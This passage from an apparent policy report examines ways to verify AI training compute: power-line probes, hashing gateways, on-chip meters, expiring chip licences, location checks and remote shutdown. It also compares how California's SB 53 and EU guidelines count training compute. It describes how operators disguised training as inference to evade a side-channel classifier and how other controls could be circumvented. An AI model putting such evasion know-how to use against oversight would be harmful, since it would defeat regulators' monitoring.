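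A regulator also can't rely on the readings if the data-centre operator is dishonest, because they pass through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second, in five-second windows.

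The 930 recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. The recordings captured each model during both training and inference (running a finished model to produce answers). A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen.

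The method distinguishes training from inference by detecting the parameter update at the end of each training step. This update follows the forward and backward passes and doesn't occur during inference. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less power, and the probe detects the dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the remaining one. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%. They designed that rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might well evade detection more often.

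The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days. Even an imperfect detector could therefore deter a company in a hurry.

The experiment used one chip, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands. An auditor would need physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site. The probe also shows only what kind of work a chip is doing, so the auditor would still need to know how many chips took part and for how long to estimate the size of a run.

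### Checking the traffic in and out of a data centre

Another proposal puts the measuring equipment on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway device for this purpose and assesses its feasibility, but reports no experimental results.

The device would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different string. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator has to keep the original data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the original data for those hashes to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the declared work and check whether it produces the recorded output. The auditor learns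 whether the records match without reading them.

Random checks can be quite powerful. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

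The device also addresses the operator's fear that the auditor will steal secrets, because an optical splitter on the auditor's line lets the operator see exactly what the auditor receives. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which is an advantage when the two sides are rival states. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

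The gateway is meant to make it infeasible to send out the results of a secret training run unnoticed, but it would not directly prevent the run. It works only if somebody guards the building against hidden connections. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared data centres. They acknowledge that repeating an AI computation exactly is difficult, so the results may not match exactly when they are later compared.

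### Counting operations on the chip

A meter inside each chip would be the most direct way to count computation. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, the data it exchanges and the power it uses. Ansari describes a suggestion from researchers at RAND, an American research institute, to adapt these counters and add a limit set by a licence. This would be the cheapest kind of on-chip meter because most of the circuitry already exists.

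But the counters were meant to help engineers find faults, and anyone with enough control over the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest option against a dishonest owner, but suitable for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. Another review that Ansari cites found no working prototype of a meter reliable enough for governance.

Such a meter needs attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about its own state or activity. The H100 also has a version of this. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its internal software has a valid signature, and it can then sign a report that another computer verifies. Cloud companies use these reports to assure customers that nobody else on the machine can read their data. A regulator would need the chip to be protected from its own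 owner, which this system was not designed to do.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that this kind of protected computing did not yet work across many GPUs at once, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support it. Until it works across a whole cluster, attestation is better suited to small tasks, such as proving that a developer ran a particular safety test, than to a frontier training run.

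A related idea is to keep a verifiable record of the training. Software on the chip would save snapshots of the model's parameters at intervals and send a hash of each to a server that the inspector trusts. The inspector could later repeat the training between two snapshots and check whether the result matched the later one. Such a record could show how a developer produced a model and how much computing it took, but researchers still lack an efficient protocol with proven security.

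### Allowances that run out

A meter measures a chip's computation but cannot stop it, so engineers have proposed combining the meter with a licence that must be renewed. In a design by James Petrie that Ansari describes, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block guards a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work.

A block on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance. The allowance shrinks as the chip works, and when it reaches zero the block switches off its circuitry and the chip stops functioning. Each request contains a new random number, so an old licence should not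 work again.

Only the holder of the private key, whether a manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments, can create a licence. The chip contains no secret that could be used to make one.

Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. The transistor count supports this, since 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The share of area could differ because a chip packs some kinds of transistor more densely than others. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add proper defences against physical attack. But even if those defences made every block five times larger, the blocks would use only 2.5% of the transistors, so space on the chip seems to be one of the smaller obstacles.

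RAND researchers have described a milder version, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A 29-day training run would then take about eight years. Intel has used a similar principle commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Nobody has yet shown that an AI chip can enforce such a limit against an owner determined to defeat it.

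### Why a per-chip allowance cannot cap a training run

Suppose a regulator wants to cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and uses 40% of that speed. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and reach 10^26 after 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. Each chip has then performed 10^22 operations, so the regulator might choose 10^22 as the allowance for every chip.

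Another developer has 100,000 of the same chips, which together reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, when each has performed only 10^21. With an allowance of 10^22 per chip, they could run for the full 289 days and perform ten times as much computation as the cap permits. If the regulator lowered the allowance to 10^21, the smaller developer would have to stop at a tenth of the cap.

| Allowance per chip | 10,000 chips stop at | 100,000 chips stop at |
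|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The lower allowance would also stop chips that never train anything. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed uses up 10^21 operations in 29 days, whether it is training a model, answering questions or simulating the weather.

A per-chip allowance therefore cannot cap a run unless the system can identify which chips are working together. Renewals help only partly. The issuer could add up the allowances it had granted to one developer and refuse the next request, but it would need to know how much of that computation went into a single run. If the developer supplied that information, the technical cap would depend on the kind of self-reporting it was supposed to replace. The system would also need a legal definition of when one run ends and another begins.

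### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is meant to supply the missing information. Petrie and colleagues set it out in a 2025 report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They would put a second processor, called the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip instead of scattering small blocks across the chip. Both would share an enclosure that detects tampering.

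As Ansari describes the design, all instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which encrypts and authenticates them. The processor can count operations. Because it also handles communication with other chips, it can help total the operations across a cluster without counting any twice. It could record hashes of the training data and check which training methods the developer used. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

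FlexHEG could also support negative claims, such as a developer's claim that it did not carry out a large training run. For example, if each of the 100,000 chips in a cluster performed 10^21 operations in a month, the cluster performed 10^26 in total. If the developer can account for 98% of these as inference, at most 2 × 10^24 remain unexplained, which is too few for a training run above 10^25 operations that month. A simple meter could measure the total but couldn't confirm that 98% of it was inference.

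The guarantee processor could enforce rules through operating licences that expire unless renewed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that renewal might require approval from all or most of a defined group of governments. They also recommend open-source designs for the processor's security core so that outsiders can inspect its logic.

FlexHEG remains a proposal. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to handle simpler rules. They think a high standard of physical security could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip, and any slowdown matters a great deal because all of the chip's traffic has to go through the processor. Petrie and colleagues originally proposed fully automatic compliance checks on the device, but they now consider these unlikely to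 be feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

### Limits on networking

A simpler approach is to fix in advance which chips can work together. Chips in a large training run must exchange enormous amounts of data, so limiting fast connections also limits the size of the cluster. In a "fixed set" design, a chip could communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, often called a pod. Ansari mentions a proposal to limit communication outside the pod to less than one gigabyte per second.

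A fixed set of chips would solve part of the allowance problem. If a pod can contain at most 10,000 chips and each chip has an allowance of 10^22, the pod cannot exceed 10^26 without a renewal. The regulator would no longer have to ask the developer which chips belong to a run, as long as the run stays inside one pod.

That condition is becoming harder to rely on, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips. No one has published an analysis of what speed limit would prevent the largest training runs without restricting ordinary scientific supercomputing. Ansari classifies limits built into chips as speculative and limits on external networking equipment as near-term.

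Checking a cluster's configuration may prove more useful than restricting it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips so that the hardware can confirm which chips belong to a cluster. An auditor could then multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time and compare the result with the computation the developer claims to have used. The encryption would also help protect the model from theft, which gives developers their own reason to want it.

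### Location checks

Location checks are meant to detect whether chips have gone to countries where the United States forbids their export. They don't measure the size of a training run, but they matter here because they are the furthest advanced of the controls that involve the chips themselves, and because a regulator can't apply any on-site control to chips it can't locate.

The main method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres, which rules out China. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so there the limit is nearer 400 kilometres. A reply after 30 milliseconds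 is much less informative, because the chip could be thousands of kilometres away or nearby on a slow connection.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, found that software-only location verification would be feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari reports the estimated cost as less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen reference servers. A later IAPS report by Avellar and a co-author, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a range of methods that officials could introduce in about a year.

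Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared methods more systematically. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timed signals met all four criteria.

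The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of those two methods. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Simulation was probably the only option, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. One estimate is that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but officials see only the schemes they uncover. The result is strong evidence about which method is better value, but much weaker evidence about how much smuggling either would catch. Feldgoise acknowledges that timed signals have serious limitations and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

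Nvidia introduced a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. On 30 November 2026, as part of its expanded compliance programme, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. Martin adds that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person.

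The service so far covers 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The owners of those chips presumably installed it willingly, so making it compulsory for neoclouds will be a better test. The proposed Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

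All these checks assume that the response comes from the right chip, but someone with physical access may be able to defeat the secret key that identifies it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Data centres hold tens of thousands of nearly identical chips, so the method would have to detect much finer differences there.

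### Remote shutdown

An authority could shut down a chip remotely either by sending it a signal to stop or by declining to renew a licence that the chip needs to keep running. Most detailed proposals use the expiring licence, because an owner could block a stop signal by disconnecting the chip. However, a fault at the licence issuer could eventually stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

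A chip could also lose its licence if it reached a compute limit, if it failed a location check or if its owner refused an inspection. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine several of these ideas in a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent any training run above an agreed threshold. Their plan includes compute caps in the hardware, expiring licences, fixed sets of chips and a worldwide chip registry. They concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that need hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

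Other researchers are more sceptical. An earlier survey of compute governance, which Ansari quotes, described remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven". Ansari thinks the engineering needs research and development, but that politics is the greater obstacle, since few countries would buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Requiring several governments to agree before chips are switched off might reassure them, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Under another proposal, several parties would each use their own key to approve every large training run, but it doesn't yet specify what happens when one of them fails to respond.

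### How long new hardware would take

Some hardware-enabled controls could arrive fairly soon. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers can add some functions to existing chips through software updates. Software location checks are an example. A meter or an off-switch that has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner probably needs a new chip.

Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If companies began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. AI may shorten the design work, but it will do less to speed up the replacement of chips companies have already bought.

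These dates make it hard to rely on hardware to govern the next few generations of models. Ansari also warns that metered chips depend on the cooperation of a few manufacturers, whose dominance may weaken over the same period. A metered chip limits only its owner, and older chips in other data centres would continue to run without a meter.

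## What counts as one training run: the legal definition and the machine's count

Even if every AI chip had a reliable meter, the readings alone would not show whether a developer had crossed a legal threshold, because the thresholds apply to models and a meter counts operations on a chip. The law has to specify which operations count towards each model, and California and the EU do so differently.

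A hypothetical developer does four pieces of work for one new model. It uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. It uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating synthetic data (machine-written text to train on) with one of the company's older models takes 1.5 × 10^25. The developer also used 2 × 10^25 on an earlier pretraining attempt, which engineers abandoned after finding a fault and from which they kept nothing.

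Pretraining and reinforcement learning add up to 9 × 10^25. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and adding the abandoned run brings it to 1.25 × 10^26. Whether the project crosses a threshold of 10^26 therefore depends on which of these the definition includes, even if everyone agrees on all four numbers.

Outside analysts would probably publish a lower figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, which here used 7 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler's $70 million cost estimate for 10^26 operations also covers only that final run. An analyst who published 7 × 10^25 and a company that reported 1.05 × 10^26 could both be right.

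### California's rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises this as pretraining plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On that reading, the example project's total is 9 × 10^25 operations, so its model is not a frontier model.

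Neither synthetic data nor abandoned runs appear in the statute. But the total "shall include" the listed kinds of work, and lawyers often read "include" as introducing examples rather than a complete list. An official could therefore argue that the computation that produced the synthetic data was used to train the model. That would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and the model would be covered. Counting the abandoned run would be harder to justify, since it contributed nothing to the finished model.

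An abandoned run can also matter in California because the definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 and gives up after 2 × 10^25. A meter would show a fifth of the threshold, but the company's plan made it a frontier developer from the first day of training. It is unclear whether it remains one after giving up, because the statute uses the present tense and the company no longer intends to use that much computing power.

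### The EU's rule

The project's pretraining alone uses seven times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. The details of the count would matter much more if it did. California and the EU would then have the same threshold, but this project could be above it in the EU and below it in California.

The Act's preamble includes synthetic data in the cumulative total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of computation that "contributed or will contribute" to a model's capabilities, and of computation a provider may leave out.

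Under the Commission's rule, the computation used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data is publicly accessible, even if the provider discards the data. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the provider must count the computation for all 100. This can decide whether a project crosses a compute threshold. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to write one token, because writing takes only a forward pass, so 1.5 × 10^25 operations produce about 7.5 trillion tokens. If the provider kept a tenth of those tokens and counted only the computation for them, they would add 1.5 × 10^24 operations to the project's other 9 × 10^25, for a total of 9.15 × 10^25. Counting all the tokens, as the rule requires, brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26.

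Providers don't have to count computation that improved the model only through what people learnt from it. The Commission's examples are exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data. An abandoned pretraining run also seems to be exempt, provided that the model uses nothing from it.

But engineers often keep part of an abandoned run. Suppose they had saved a snapshot of the parameters after 1.5 × 10^25 operations, before the fault appeared, and started the new pretraining from there. The guidelines include the computation behind any existing parameters that go into a model, so the EU total would rise to 1.2 × 10^26. California's total would presumably rise too, from 9 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26, since the work before the snapshot would now look like part of the original training run. The chips perform the same number of operations whether or not anyone reuses the snapshot.

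The guidelines also contain two counting rules for different thresholds. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider counts the cumulative computation. For other models, the provider counts only the computation that directly contributed to updating the parameters. The computation spent generating synthetic data can therefore push a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but not past the lower threshold of 10^23, which the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

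None of this is settled law, because the guidelines do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, records that the Commission raised the figure from 10^22 to 10^23. The Commission explained that some of the models behind the lower figure came from academic and non-profit researchers and did not represent what the Act should cover. Less than three months passed between the start of the consultation and publication, and a chip maker that had built the draft rule into its hardware would have had the wrong threshold before it shipped any chips.

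### Counting everything

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much wider count. They would count everything the developer spent to produce the finished system, including discarded attempts, because each exclusion gives companies a reason to reclassify their work. The two main exceptions are free, openly available resources that existed before the project, and work done only to reduce risks to society, which a developer near a threshold might otherwise cut back.

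| Work | FLOP | SB 53 | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Chip meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Recorded |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless purely for safety | Recorded |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Counts unless public | Counts | Recorded |
| Abandoned run | 2 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Need not count if nothing survives | Counts | Recorded |
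| Total | | 9 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The wide count matches the meter in this example only because none of the reinforcement learning was purely for safety. Suppose a quarter of it, 5 × 10^24, only taught the model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would subtract that amount. The Commission would count it because the training changes the parameters, and California's rule makes no exception for it either. The chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is learning to refuse criminal requests or to write better software.

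### What the hardware can observe

The H100's existing counters measure how much work a chip does, but not which model the work was for or why someone ordered it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) draws the same distinction for cloud providers. It uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used, and treats identifying the kind of work as a separate task.

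The meter's total of 1.25 × 10^26 therefore assumes that someone has already separated this project's computation from everything else on the chips. If serving customers on the same chips took another 5 × 10^25, the meter would read 1.75 × 10^26. The gap could be far larger for a popular model, because serving it can eventually take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

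Safety tests cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The Commission lets providers leave evaluations and red-teaming out of the count because these tests diagnose a model without improving it, but a meter records their operations along with the rest.

Metering does have an advantage over billing records. A counter on the chip would measure operations directly, while converting chip-hours into operations requires an assumption about how hard the chips worked. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model had used 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed that the chips achieved 50% of their peak speed, which gave 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Over the range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues found for language models, the total could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

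### Number precision and repeated work

The number of operations a chip performs in an hour also depends on precision, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a cloud provider bills a customer for 48.6 million H100-hours, the customer performed 7 × 10^25 operations at 40% of the 16-bit peak speed, or 1.4 × 10^26 at 40% of the 8-bit peak. The provider therefore can't tell from the chip-hours alone whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations.

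The Commission says all operations count equally, whatever their precision. This makes the rule simple, but a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers to save money doesn't reduce its legal total, even though each operation handles less information. California's threshold counts operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point operations, while the EU's is defined only in floating-point operations. A meter would have to keep separate tallies to measure compute under both laws.

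Chips also perform operations that training doesn't strictly require. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recalculate them later. If they recalculate all of them, the computer in effect repeats the forward pass, and each token takes about 8N operations instead of 6N.

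In the example project, that would raise the metered figure for pretraining from 7 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25 without changing the finished model. Adding reinforcement learning would bring the total to about 1.13 × 10^26, which is above the threshold even without the synthetic data or the abandoned run.

The Commission lets providers leave recalculation out, whereas Casper and colleagues would include it. The Commission accepts both the 6ND formula, which omits recalculation, and estimates based on the chip's own counters, which include it. Two providers could therefore train identical models in the same way, follow the guidelines and report figures a third apart. The gaps could be even larger under SB 27, which leaves the choice of counting method open.

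Some operations have no effect on the result. In a technique called dropout, the computer sets randomly chosen values inside the model to zero during training, which tends to make the finished model more reliable. The chip may still carry out the multiplications by zero. Casper and colleagues would count these too, because the hardware performed them and dropout usually helps.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The student can learn a great deal with comparatively little computation, because much of what it learns comes from computation already used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. Its developer made it partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million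 excludes the computation used to make R1. Casper and colleagues doubt that any accounting standard can work well if it leaves out the computation used to train teachers.

They also reported that the Commission's draft guidelines counted the teacher's training. The final guidelines do not require this, but they do count the forward passes in which a teacher generates non-public data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher, 2 × 10^24 to generate non-public training text with it, and 5 × 10^24 to train a student on that text. Under the final guidelines the student's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be 9.7 × 10^25.

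Lawyers disagree on how to read the guidelines. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that a smaller version of a general-purpose model is also a general-purpose model if the original met the test, because the original's computation carries over. The guidelines' annex seems to contradict this, but the main text gives it some support. There the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and says it will treat whatever a provider develops from its own pretraining run as the same model. On that view, a student model might inherit its teacher's legal status even though its own training computation is below the threshold.

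I think the annex is the better guide to the arithmetic because it deals specifically with distillation, but a careful company would ask the Commission before relying on it. Meter readings would not settle the question, because the chips that trained the student would show only 5 × 10^24 operations, and the record of the teacher's training might be a year old and on another company's machines.

### When someone else modifies the model

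The EU has a separate test for a company that modifies another company's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more operations than training a small one, so a fixed number would have treated changes to large models more strictly.

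Suppose company A has trained a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B adds reinforcement learning that takes 2 × 10^25. B does not become a provider, because it has used less than a third of A's figure, which is 2.33 × 10^25. But if B can't find out or estimate A's figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the systemic-risk threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24. B has used six times that amount, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. If A had done the work itself, the 2 × 10^25 would have counted towards A's total. The chips perform the same operations on the same parameters in all three cases, but the legal result depends on who ordered the work and what that company knew.

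California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, which B would not have reached. SB 53 has no separate test for fine-tuning. If B had used 4 × 10^25, the modified model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26, apparently enough to make it a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and B used only 4 × 10^25. On a literal reading, there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it. A court might avoid this result by attributing A's training run to B, since the statute counts the original run. Under the EU's test, B would clearly be the provider, because 4 × 10^25 is more than a third of 7 × 10^25.

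### Work spread over dates and providers

Neither California nor the EU starts a new count when a developer pauses. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of pretraining until after its release, and tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total. Suppose a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^25 and then uses 2 × 10^24 each month to update it. The sixth update takes the total to 1.02 × 10^26, though none of the updates is large. By then the developer may have moved the model to different chips, in which case no single meter would have recorded the full total.

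A developer may also turn one pretrained model into several products. If it uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and then makes two versions with 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning each, the hardware performs 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. Under California's rule, the shared pretraining counts toward each version, so each totals 9 × 10^25 and neither is a frontier model. Both versions might count toward one total under the Commission's broad idea of a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that legislators may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models, partly because closely related versions often behave alike.

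Work can be spread over several computers for ordinary reasons. The developer in the example might make its first attempt at pretraining in its own data centre, then rent one cloud for pretraining and a cheaper one for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The three readings would be 2 × 10^25 for the data centre, 7 × 10^25 for the first cloud and 3.5 × 10^25 for the second. Each is below 10^26, and Ansari notes that cloud records do not extend beyond the individual provider. Combining them would require a shared register that links each piece of work to a model.

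### Making the meter's count the law

A legislature could avoid many of these problems by adopting the meter's count as its definition. The law could say that a project reaches the legal threshold when its chips have performed 10^26 operations, whatever the operations were for. Electricity companies already bill households this way, by the amount the meter records and regardless of how it was used.

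With this change, developers and regulators would no longer argue over synthetic data or recalculated activations, and companies would gain nothing by describing training as research. It would also help California's Department of Technology, whose first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the department to favour definitions that are simple to apply and verifiable.

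The department must also favour definitions that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. A metered definition does this less well. A developer that planned to use 9 × 10^25 operations could reach 1.1 × 10^26 if a run failed partway through and it had to start again. The definition might also give a developer close to the threshold a reason to continue a faulty run rather than restart it, and some faults found during training may concern safety.

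The metered definition would also cover other projects that the present laws leave out. Two developers might train the same model on the same data, but one might have so little memory that it had to recalculate its activations. The extra operations would put only that developer over the threshold. Extensive safety testing could also put a project over the threshold unless the law exempted it, and applying the exemption would again require somebody to decide what each operation was for.

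It would also miss projects that the law now includes. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 more. The company's meters show 2 × 10^25, while the Commission's rule on reused parameters gives a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The meters also leave out the computation used to generate any data the company buys from another firm's model, because it ran on the seller's chips. Casper and colleagues would add a separate cost threshold partly for this reason, since a purchase leaves an invoice even when the buyer can't learn how much computation was used.

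A legislature could respond by adding up the readings from every chip that contributed to a model, including the seller's chips and those of whoever trained the original model. But it would then have to define which chips contributed and from what date to count, and the meter was supposed to make those definitions unnecessary.

Raising the threshold to allow for overheads would not solve the problem either, because no single adjustment works for every developer. In the example, the metered total is 39% higher than California's, so a legislature might set the metered threshold at 1.39 × 10^26. But a developer with no failed runs and no synthetic data would have two equal totals. It could train a model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations and stay under the new threshold, although it would be well over the present one. AB 1's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover the example project on every count, but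 it would create the same dispute for projects a tenth of the size.

The meter would be more useful as a check on an itemised account, which Casper and colleagues would require from developers in any case. The account would list each activity, its purpose, how much computation it used and why the developer had left anything out. In the example, the authority would start from the metered total of 1.25 × 10^26. A developer in California would then have to explain deducting 2 × 10^25 for the abandoned run and 1.5 × 10^25 for the synthetic data, and an official could accept the first deduction and question the second.

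## When the compute number misses the law's purpose

Suppose the official and the developer settle every deduction and agree that the project used 9 × 10^25 operations. They then know which side of a threshold the model falls on, but they may still not know whether it is the kind of model the legislature was worried about. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act addresses systemic risk. Both laws use training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure.

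A proxy is over-inclusive when it catches harmless runs and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. Moving a threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Which error matters more depends on what the number triggers. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. For that purpose, a report on a harmless model wastes only a little paperwork and official time, while a dangerous model below the threshold leaves the state without a report. If the number were instead a cap built into chips, over-inclusion would be more serious because it would stop harmless projects.

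### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less compute than that figure, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

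The low figures don't seem to come from counting only part of the training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish confirmed the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and would owe a transparency report for that model, but not for a smaller one that also advanced the frontier.

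McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and outsiders cannot check the claim because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret. A company may also benefit from looking efficient. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a threshold of 10^25, which would bring more Claude models under regulation. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes the claim more believable than if Anthropic had used it to ask for lighter rules.

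If it is true, the problem extends to technical controls. backslashN worries about international agreements that would monitor every cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Such agreements rest on the assumption that dangerous models need a lot of compute. The less compute they need, the more clusters inspectors have to find.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in went unreported

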